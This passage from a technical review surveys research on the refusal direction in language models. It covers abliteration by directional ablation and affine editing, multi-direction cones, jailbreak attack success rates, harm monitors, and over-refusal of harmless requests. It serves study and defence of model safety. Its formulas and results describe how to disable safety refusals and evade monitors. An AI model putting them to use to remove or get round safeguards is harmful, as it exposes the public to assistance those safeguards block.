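### HarmBench and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues compared the ablation with other attacks using HarmBench, a benchmark with its own classifier for deciding whether a reply complies. They ran 159 harmful requests on six models, with and without each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). The table gives attack success rates. GCG, the gradient-based search for an adversarial string, optimises a new string for every request, while the ablation is the same for all requests.

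| Model | No attack | GCG | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 34.5% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 36.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 83.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | not tested | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Ablation matched GCG on Qwen but did worse on Llama-2 with its system prompt, where ablation's success rate fell as model size increased. Removing the system prompt raised ablation's success rate above 60% on all three Llama-2 models. All the GCG figures are for runs with the system prompt, so they are not comparable with the last column.

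Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. That difference alone does not explain the result, because giving Llama-2's system prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered the success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5% on Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% on Qwen 14B. Across 12 different system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2 appears to follow system-level instructions more closely in general.

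The Llama-2 results limit the claim that refusal requires this direction. If a model still refuses after the ablation because of instructions in its system prompt, it has some way of refusing that does not depend on the ablated direction. This gives an open-weight model little practical protection, since anyone who runs a downloaded copy also writes the system prompt.

### A permanent edit

The HarmBench results come from abliterated models, whose weights already contained the edit, so people can use them without knowing anything about activations. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing for this edit costs under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

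"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" argued that publishing the method did not substantially change the risks of releasing open models, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal. The paper's own comparison supports this. After fine-tuning on 243 harmful requests with compliant answers, Llama-3 8B refused nothing and the classifier rated 8% of its replies safe, a slightly stronger effect than ablation had. Unlike ablation, however, fine-tuning requires someone to assemble harmful answers as well as requests.

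People probably publish more edited models when editing takes less effort. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The count covers every method of removing safeguards, including fine-tuning. Producers published about 89 such models a month before an automated abliteration tool came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. 10a Labs also found 8,164 compressed copies that other accounts had made to run on ordinary computers. These copies stay online if the original is removed. The figures count repositories and do not measure how much harm anyone did with them.

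### Effects on other abilities

Arditi and colleagues compared each model's scores on standard tests before and after the edit, because an edit that disabled refusal by damaging the whole model would provide little evidence about refusal. The averages below are calculated from their results for all 13 models.

| Test | Subject | Average change (points) | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 (Qwen 7B) |
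| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 (Qwen 1.8B) |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.8 | −6.3 (Qwen 7B) |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | −3.2 | −5.9 (Yi 6B) |

On the first three tests, most changes are too small to distinguish from noise, but the TruthfulQA score fell in every model. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a truthful answer often has to reject the premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B denied that the government was lying, while the edited version offered reasons why officials might hide the truth. Refusing a request and contradicting a user may therefore rely on some of the same mechanisms.

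Part of the drop in TruthfulQA scores comes from the choice of direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same drop when they ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They then used gradient descent to find a direction that removes refusal while changing harmless replies as little as possible. When they ablated that direction instead, the drop was 40% smaller on average, so the difference-in-means direction seems to contain something besides refusal.

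Some abliterations reduce a model's abilities more than these averages suggest. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared several tools and found that GSM8K scores changed by between +1.5 and −18.8 points, depending on the tool and the model. Mathematics was the most sensitive of the abilities tested, possibly because one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

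Standard tests also miss changes in judgement. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) had two models and their abliterated versions predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, for 21,600 predictions in total. The abliterated versions predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, even though no model refused. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen.

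Fafuła did not test an edit along a random direction, so the optimism could come from changing the weights in any direction. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) show why this control matters in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They forced models to begin a reply with a harmful opening, let them continue, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. Unedited models with at least 8 billion parameters were less likely to say they had intended these replies than replies they had written freely. Ablating the refusal direction in six models nearly eliminated this difference, but in most cases ablating a random direction also reduced it.

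### The affine correction

Directional ablation sets an activation's component along the refusal direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that nothing guarantees this. Typical activations can lie far from the origin, and harmless prompts may have a large average component along the direction. Refusal would then be an affine function of the activation, which means a linear function plus a constant. Their method, affine concept editing, includes the constant:

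x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx) + r̂(r̂ᵀμ) + αr

Here μ is the mean activation on harmless prompts, and r is the difference-in-means vector. The first two terms are ordinary ablation. The third adds back the average component along r for harmless prompts. The last term controls refusal. Setting α = 0 leaves the component at its harmless mean, and setting α = 1 moves it to its harmful mean.

Suppose harmless prompts average 4 along the direction and harmful ones average 10, so r has length 6. The table shows where each edit moves three prompts.

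| Edit | Harmless prompt at 4 | Harmful prompt at 10 | Harmful prompt at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting r | −2 | 4 | 7 |
| Affine edit, α = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Affine edit, α = 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Subtracting r moves the average harmful prompt to the right place but pushes the harmless prompt well outside its usual range. Arditi and colleagues measured the damage from each edit by testing how well the edited models predicted text generated by the original models. For Llama-3 8B, the average loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Ablation does little damage when the harmless mean is close to zero. In the example, the harmless mean is 4, so ablation moves every prompt to a value that may have been rare in the later layers' input.

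Marshall and colleagues compared plain ablation with the affine edit on Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that processes text through a running memory instead of a transformer's attention. With plain ablation, the model answered a harmful request with a string of digits and word fragments, but with the affine edit at α = 0 it gave a coherent, compliant answer. After inspecting the activations, they concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in this model, unlike in Llama 2.

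At any fixed α, the affine edit differs from ablation only by a vector that is the same for every prompt, so a linear probe can learn the same amount from either set of edited activations. Yet the model was fluent after the affine edit and broken after ablation, which shows that linear erasure doesn't guarantee a working model. Gibberish after plain ablation is therefore not evidence of a robust defence, because the same model may comply under a correctly centred edit.

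The affine edit also gave more predictable control in the ten models that Marshall and colleagues tested, including Llama 3 70B. When they only added multiples of r to Llama 3 8B, the same setting could make the model refuse a harmful prompt but not a harmless one, because the harmful prompt already had a larger component along the direction. The affine edit replaces the existing component, so the model responded much more similarly to the two kinds of prompt. They still had to overshoot the two means slightly for the best results, and in some models no method fully controlled refusal. Replacing the projection with more sophisticated erasure methods such as LEACE did not help in preliminary tests and often made the results worse. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their estimate of the direction may be flawed, or that erasing refusal completely may require a nonlinear method.

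### Use, meaning and uniqueness

Both interventions are evidence that the direction helps determine whether these models refuse. They do not show what the direction represents, whether other directions have the same effect, or whether larger or newer models have such a direction.

The evidence on what the direction represents is mixed. Arditi and colleagues gave the edited Llama-3 8B a list of harmful and harmless requests and asked which it should reject. It picked out the same harmful ones as the original model, although its reasons made little sense. In this one example, the model could still recognise harmful requests without the direction. But they also found that the direction already separated harmful from harmless prompts in four base models, which had not yet had chat or safety training. Base models do not refuse requests by default, so the direction probably began as a representation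 of something else, which safety training then connected to refusal.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tests more directly what the refusal direction represents. It adds a question to each harmless instruction asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Shifting the activations along a separately estimated harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Shifting them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", even though the same shift makes a model refuse when the question is absent. A model can therefore refuse a request that it classifies as harmless, so a monitor based on the refusal direction does not necessarily measure harm.

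The experiments also do not show that there is only one direction whose removal stops refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues report finding several.

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to extract the direction. They acknowledge that their extraction method relies on heuristics and is probably not optimal, that all their measures of model coherence are flawed, and that their analysis of how an adversarial suffix suppresses the direction covers only one model and one suffix. They also warn that the findings may not extend to larger, proprietary or future models. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) found that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder in open models released since then.

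## Experiments on whether refusal has one direction or several

Difference-in-means returns one vector for any pair of prompt sets, so it cannot show whether other directions would also stop refusal. Researchers have looked for more by training directions, dividing harmful prompts into regions, and comparing different kinds of refusal. They have found many directions that affect refusal, but it is much less clear whether these act on several mechanisms or all act on the same one.

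### Searching by gradient descent

Wollschläger and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train the direction itself. Starting from a random vector r, gradient descent lowers a weighted sum of three losses:

L(r) = a·L_ablate + b·L_add + c·L_retain

Three losses are used to train a refusal direction r. L_ablate is low when the model answers harmful requests with r ablated, and L_add is low when adding r makes the model refuse harmless requests. L_retain penalises any change that ablating r makes to the model's replies to harmless requests. Ablating the trained directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting the trained directions worked better, on average, than subtracting the difference-in-means direction.

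The researchers then searched for whole regions of such directions. A concept cone contains every non-negative combination of a set of basis vectors:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

Every direction in the cone has to control refusal. The coefficients on the basis vectors cannot be negative because reversing one could reverse its effect. The basis vectors are perpendicular, which stops the search from returning N near-copies of one direction. With two basis vectors the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is the space inside the corner of a box.

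Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions at random from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply beyond four dimensions. The researchers suggest that larger models have room for more directions because their residual streams are wider.

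A cone can exist even if refusal depends on a single reading. Suppose the model refuses whenever t̂·h exceeds a threshold, and t̂ points down the middle of the cone:

t̂ = (b₁ + … + b_N) / √N

Each basis vector then has a cosine of 1/√N with t̂, and every other direction in the cone has a larger cosine. Ablating a basis vector removes 1/N of the reading. If a prompt's reading is 1.8 and refusal requires 1.5, ablating any one of five basis vectors leaves 1.44, and the model complies. All five perpendicular directions therefore control refusal, although the decision depends only on t̂. This account also predicts that directions at the edge of the cone work least well, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that the basis vectors tended to fail first. But the account works only if the reading starts slightly above the threshold. If it started at 3.6, ablating one of the five would leave 2.88,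 and the model would still refuse.

One result suggests that the directions differ in more than strength. For each prompt, the researchers tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective. With few tries, this worked better than repeatedly sampling replies with one fixed direction, so different directions may work on different prompts. The advantage disappeared with many tries.

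### Representational independence

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, because ablating a direction v̂ can change the component along a perpendicular direction r̂ in later layers. The ablation itself leaves the component along r̂ unchanged, but later layers compute their contributions from the altered activation, and those contributions may differ along r̂. For example, suppose a later layer adds an amount along r̂ equal to the activation's component along v̂. An activation that enters this layer with 3 along v̂ and 1 along r̂ leaves with 4 along r̂. If v̂ is ablated first, the activation leaves with 1 along r̂.

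Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer considered,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

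and the same is true with λ and μ exchanged. In words, ablating one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other.

A search with a penalty for violating independence found several directions, each nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found before it. Each suppressed refusal better than a random vector, but later ones were weaker. This could be because the model has few such directions, or because each extra constraint makes the search harder.

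The researchers then ablated several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. The attack success rate rose with each one and passed that of the difference-in-means direction at four. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of distinct mechanisms, but a single reading could produce it too. If k perpendicular directions have cosines c₁ to c_k with t̂, ablating them all leaves a fraction

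1 − (c₁² + … + c_k²)

of the reading, which also falls with every direction added. Representational independence shows that neither direction feeds the other. Both could still feed the same decision.

The search may also be biased towards similar directions. Its target replies came from the same model with the difference-in-means direction ablated or added, so every search had the same target outputs. The researchers acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

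### Directions that overlap

Perpendicular directions are convenient for mathematics, but a model need not arrange its refusal directions that way. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026), in *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, look for related directions with a self-organising map. This is a small grid of points that a training rule spreads over a cloud of data. At each step, the rule picks an activation x and moves each point w towards it:

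w ← w + αθ(x − w)

Here α is the step size, and θ is largest for the point nearest x and smaller for points further away on the grid. A map with a single point settles close to the average of the data. Subtracting the harmless average from that point gives approximately the difference-in-means direction, so the method generalises the usual estimate. A map with several points gives one direction for each region of the harmful prompts. Many of these directions had moderate or high cosine similarities with one another.

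The table shows attack success rates on 159 HarmBench requests. The "trained direction" is the most effective single direction that Piras and colleagues obtained with Wollschläger and colleagues' method. The last model was trained to redirect harmful activations as a defence.

| Model | Difference-in-means | Trained direction | Two map directions | Best result with two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
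| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B, defended | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

Several directions did better than one in every model, but the reason seems to vary. In Gemma 2 9B, one well-chosen direction achieved most of the gain, so the difference-in-means direction was a poor choice. In Llama-2 7B, neither single direction had much effect, but seven together did. The size of that gap is uncertain because Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the 22.6% success rate that Arditi and colleagues reported for ablating one direction in this model. Piras and colleagues also selected each set of map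 directions by measuring success on separate harmful prompts, so the comparison with difference-in-means mixes the effect of using more directions with that of searching more thoroughly.

Ablating several map directions may also remove information that has little to do with refusal. The difference between two of them is

(wᵢ − μ) − (wⱼ − μ) = wᵢ − wⱼ

where μ is the harmless average. It points from one kind of harmful prompt to another and could represent topic. In Llama-2 7B, ablating seven directions moved the harmful and harmless averages closer together, from a distance of 8.8 to 2.2. It also reduced the typical distance of harmful prompts from their own average from 5.9 to 1.3, so the edit removed much of what distinguished harmful prompts from one another.

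Refusal in some newer models seems harder to explain with one direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested Qwen3 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ablating the difference-in-means direction gave a success rate of 80% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 51% at 4 billion, 7% at 8 billion and 6% at 14 billion. Winninger then looked for the directions along which a nonlinear classifier's output changes fastest between harmful and harmless prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 20% after ablating one of these directions, 62% after three and 73% after five. In the 14-billion-parameter model, ablating five gave only 19%. Ablating up to ten random directions did not change refusal in either model.

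However, when Winninger added each of the five directions to the 8-billion-parameter model on harmless prompts, only the first clearly caused refusal. The second did so on some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the others had no meaningful effect. The extra directions may carry information that refusal requires, such as what the request is about, without being able to trigger it. Winninger acknowledges that a mistake in the implementation could also explain why adding them did not reliably cause refusal. The method also reads activations at one fixed point, so it could miss a decision that forms during the reasoning.

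Refusal also appears to be redundant in the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods of choosing which neurons to edit to make a model refuse. In four models, the top 1% of neurons chosen by each method overlapped by only 3–6%, yet editing either set made the model refuse. Different edits can therefore have the same effect, but this is equally compatible with one mechanism that can be triggered in several ways and with several separate mechanisms.

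### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those that are too vague to answer, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that it has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, built 11 sets of prompts that cover these cases, several types of harmful request, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each set in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

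The directions were clearly different. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for vague or unsupported requests.

Joad and colleagues then steered the models by adding each direction. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and the unsteered model refused exactly 50 of each. Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both kinds of prompt. A direction that made the model better at telling the two apart should have increased refusals of harmful prompts and reduced refusals of harmless ones. At the reported strengths, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones with every direction.

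The style of refusal varied with the direction. The direction derived from prompts that treat the model as human produced replies about being an AI, the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those from harmful requests produced moral or legal objections.

Ablation showed larger differences. The table shows the share of originally refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing after the edit. The mixed direction is computed from prompts in all 11 sets.

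| Model | Weakest category direction | Median | Strongest | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core and also have components of their own. However, ablating a direction mixed from all the categories would work far better than ablating a single category's direction even if only the shared core controlled refusal. If each category direction combines a shared part with a private part perpendicular to all the others, and any two categories have a cosine of 0.5, then the shared part accounts for half of each direction's squared length. Ablating one category direction therefore removes only half of the shared signal. Averaging 11 directions keeps the shared part but shrinks the private parts, so ablating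 the average removes about 92% of the shared signal.

The paper's ablation results are not entirely consistent. It reports that ablating a safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves refusal rates of 30–50% in several other categories, which would suggest that refusal has more than one component. Yet ablating the general safety direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on the mixed test, and the different test prompts do not obviously explain so large a gap.

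### The strongest case for one dimension

The steering result is the best evidence that refusal has a single control. If the model refuses whenever t̂·h exceeds a threshold, adding αr changes the reading to

t̂·(h + αr) = t̂·h + α(t̂·r)

Adding a direction at a given α shifts every prompt's reading by the same amount, so the prompts with the highest original readings cross the threshold first, whichever direction the researchers add. A direction poorly aligned with t̂ needs a larger α, but every direction produces the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. If the model used several separate readings, different directions would generally push prompts into refusal in different orders, and their trade-offs would differ.

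Near-total refusal is weak evidence for this, because any direction strong enough to make a model refuse everything gives the same score. Joad and colleagues report the same parallel rise at lower strengths, where the results are more informative. The vague and unsupported categories respond more gradually, as they would if their directions had a smaller component along t̂.

They found the same behaviour using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. A small core of features was active in every kind of refusal, while many others were specific to a topic or style. Steering along an average of refusal features again raised refusal and over-refusal together, and random features had much weaker effects.

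Young cites other work in which one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama 3 8B, while smaller perpendicular directions, such as one for role-play, only modulated it. He concludes that removing refusal may not require several directions, even if the model represents it in several dimensions.

Training may produce one dominant direction because refusals in training data often start with the same words, as Labunets (2026) points out in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*. Training on each example raises the score of its first word, which pushes the final activation towards that word's output vector. If every refusal starts with "I", every example pushes the activation in much the same direction.

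Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared lengths of a set of vectors divided by the part of that sum along their strongest direction. It equals 1 when all the vectors lie on one line. For the first words of refusals, it is 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 2 if half of all refusals start with "I". In the small model OLMo 2 1B, the shifts from the harmless average to 60 harmful prompts had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The stable rank somewhat exaggerates the concentration, because any large shift common to all harmful prompts brings it close to 1.

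To test the explanation, Labunets fine-tuned versions of OLMo to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with refusals that began with between 1 and 16 different opening words. The comparison used versions that refused about equally often. More varied openings raised the stable rank, and ablating one direction then removed less of the refusal. The number of effective directions may therefore depend partly on the wording of the training data, and could differ between models.

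### Telling mechanisms from handles

A cone, an additive effect of ablation or a difference in style does not settle the question, because a single decision with several inputs could produce all of them. A rescue experiment would be more decisive. It needs two representationally independent directions, A and B, each of which stops refusal when ablated:

1. Ablate A on one set of harmful prompts and record the average change in a later layer's activations. Call this change d_A.
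2. On new prompts, ablate B so that the model complies.
3. With B still ablated, restore the later activation's component along d_A to its value in the unedited model.

If refusal returns, B was acting through the same later component as A, and both affect one mechanism. If refusal does not return, but restoring the component that B changes brings it back, B affects refusal through a separate pathway. The experiment should also be repeated with A and B swapped, and with a random component of the same size as a control.

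The later layer, where the restoration happens, has to come before the model selects its first word. Every route to refusal must eventually raise the scores of words such as "Sorry", so any two mechanisms will look alike near the output. Even at a suitable layer, a rescue could fail simply because d_A is a poor estimate of the shared component, so the experiment first has to show that restoring d_A reverses the ablation of A on new prompts.

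A simpler test uses only the model's replies. Researchers could subtract A in small steps, record the order in which prompts stop producing refusals, and repeat this with B. If both directions act on the same internal signal, the order should be roughly the same. If they control separate mechanisms, subtracting A should reliably stop refusals on some prompts where subtracting B has no effect, and vice versa.

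### Harmfulness comes before refusal

Two signals can also be separate because one comes before the other. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for such a sequence in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Chat templates put a few fixed tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. Removing those tokens greatly reduced refusal, so the researchers suspected that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens. They compared activations at the instruction's last token with those at the template's last token.

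Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused were the informative prompts, because they separate harmfulness from refusal. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests. At the end of the template, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. Activations therefore grouped by harmfulness at the first position and by the model's decision at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the directions from the two positions was only about 0.1.

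Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so measuring refusals alone cannot show that the two represent different things. The paper separates them with a causal test that asks the model whether an instruction could cause harm. For harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmful instructions from "Certainly" to "No".

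A reader of the researchers' forum post objected that "No" is an ordinary answer here, so the refusal direction had not produced a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may promote words that can express refusal, and that what counts as refusal depends on context. This weakens any claim about what the refusal direction means, but the harmfulness direction still had a different effect.

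If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a model can comply with a request that it represents as harmful. It then fails to turn that representation into a refusal, and more training on what counts as harmful may not fix this. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar gap between languages. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests translated into Swahili, yet linear probes could separate harmful from harmless Swahili prompts well. However, the two kinds of prompt differed only in their harmful phrases, so the probes may have learned to detect those words rather than anything the model uses to judge harm.

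Other evidence suggests that the harmfulness reading can be superficial. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the reading depended mainly on the instruction's last token.

The largest test is in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026), which used prompts that only one of two models refused and checked whether each model's activation score followed its own decision. On the paper's measure, a score common to all models gets 0, and a direct estimate of a model's own decision gets about 0.45. Across pairs drawn from 13 models, the typical value was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the template. This confirms that the score at the end of the instruction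 is largely independent of the model's decision, while the score at the end of the template is not.

The independent signal was a poor detector, though. The models' refusals caught about 32% of the harmful reworded requests. With the same number of false alarms, the original harmfulness monitor caught 23% when applied at the end of the instruction and 44% at the end of the template. A classifier trained on more examples, but only on their words and word pairs, caught 24%. Mishra and colleagues attribute much of the gain at the template to refusals that phrase matching had missed. Of 135 replies checked that phrase matching had counted as answers to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. A model may represent a request as harmful and still comply, but on these prompts the signal seldom added much to what a classifier could learn from the text.

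### What each answer means for defence

If refusal depends on one mechanism, disabling it affects refusal of every kind of harmful request. Extra monitors along other directions then measure the same signal, and even k perpendicular detectors multiply the shift an attacker needs by only √k. A wider gap between the usual reading and the threshold would help more. With a threshold of 1.5, doubling the reading from 1.8 to 3.6 raises the cosine an attacker's estimate needs with the true direction from about 0.41 to 0.76. An attacker with an accurate estimate would still succeed, so a defender would also need a second mechanism independent of the first. Training with varied refusal wording might help create one, but Labunets tested it only against single-direction ablation and doubts that it would be a complete defence.

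If refusal has several mechanisms, removing one leaves the others working. The defender has to find and protect each of them, and adversarial training against one direction may leave the rest exposed. An attacker with the weights can ablate them all, but Young notes that ablating each additional direction also removes some of the model's capacity. How well this protects the model then depends on how much useful ability it loses in the process.

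Whether refusal has one direction or several, testing only the difference-in-means direction can make a model look safer than it is. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating that direction succeeded on 39% of requests, while ablating a different single direction succeeded on 92%. Editing one direction may also fail to correct over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread across more components than refusals of harmful ones.

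The separation of harmfulness from refusal suggests two further defences. One is to monitor the harmfulness signal directly, which could in principle catch harmful requests that the model is about to answer, though Mishra and colleagues' results give little reason to expect much from the monitors tested so far. *HARC* (2026) pursues the other, which is to fine-tune the model to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions. Coupling could make the model refuse more reliably when it represents a request as harmful, but an attack that suppressed one signal might then weaken the other.

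## What successful jailbreak prompts do to a model's activations

Users of a hosted model cannot ablate its refusal direction, but some prompts still stop the model from refusing. One hypothesis is that these prompts mimic ablation by producing activations with a low refusal component. A defence that withstands ablation should also withstand jailbreaks if they all work this way, but it may stop only some of them if different jailbreaks act on different signals.

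### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied how a jailbreak prompt affects activations in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model they studied. They found one adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply when it follows a harmful request. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding any text.

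At the last token of the prompt, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the requests without a suffix and stayed high with random suffixes. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

The researchers then traced which parts of the model had stopped contributing to refusal. Because the residual stream is a sum, its component along the refusal direction is also a sum:

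r̂ᵀx = r̂ᵀe + r̂ᵀo₁ + r̂ᵀo₂ + …

Here e is the token's embedding, and each o is the output of one attention head or MLP. The eight attention heads that contributed most on plain harmful requests contributed far less when the adversarial suffix was present.

This seems to happen because the suffix draws these heads' attention away from the request. A head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens, and the weights add up to one, so more weight on the suffix leaves less for the request. For example, if the tokens of the harmful request have a value of 5 and those of the suffix have a value of 0, moving the weight on the request from 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the head's output from 4 to 1. In Qwen 1.8B, the heads normally put their weight on the request, but the adversarial suffix shifted much more of it away than a random suffix did.

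Arditi and colleagues did not test whether forcing attention back onto the request restores refusal, so the evidence for this last step is correlational.

### A harmfulness signal that can survive

An earlier paper, *Representation Engineering* (2023), reported an apparently opposite result. It estimated a harmfulness direction in Vicuna 13B that classified new requests with over 90% accuracy, then tested two jailbreaks. A manually written prompt bypassed the model's refusals about half the time, and an adversarial suffix did so in the vast majority of cases. The harmfulness reading stayed consistent under both, so the paper concluded that the model complied for some reason other than failing to recognise harm.

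Both findings can be right if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, since a suffix could then suppress the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* measured both signals on the same jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal fell for all types of jailbreak, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some. A detector based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

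Other jailbreaks do lower the harmfulness reading. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found lower readings for effective jailbreaks in most of the four models they tested, but the size of the drop did not predict success. In Vicuna 13B, a prompt that hides the request among poetry tasks caused one of the largest drops and succeeded 33% of the time. In Qwen1.5 14B, a prompt that casts the model as an evil confidant caused a smaller drop and succeeded 97% of the time.

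### Four families of attack on three models

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim for a single mechanism. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, they argue that adversarial attacks in general work by ablating the refusal direction. The table lists the attacks they studied and the success rates they report on the original models, averaged over three judge models.

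| Attack | How it changes the prompt | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 27.1% | 63.5% | 61.4% |
| PAIR | Repeated rewriting by another language model | 29.9% | 69.7% | 38.4% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 2.1% | 77.4% | 13.0% |
| HumanJailbreaks | Fixed templates written by people | 7.1% | 72.9% | 26.2% |

For each attack and model, the researchers took the requests on which the attack succeeded and calculated the average shift it had caused in the activations:

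s = μ(attacked) − μ(original)

They then took the cosine similarity between s and −r, the negative of the refusal direction. A value of 1 would mean that the attack moves activations, on average, in the same direction as subtracting the refusal direction does, and a value of 0 would mean that the two movements are unrelated. As a baseline, they split the same harmful and harmless prompts into two random groups and took the difference between the groups' average activations. All four attacks aligned with −r significantly better than with the baseline direction in all three models. The alignment appeared in all but the earliest layers.

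Yu and colleagues then ran a causal test. They reran the successful jailbreak prompts but reset the refusal component to its average value on the original requests, leaving every other effect of the attack in place. This is Marshall and colleagues' affine edit with α = 1. Yu and colleagues report that the reset "effectively disables all attacks".

### How much the two tests establish

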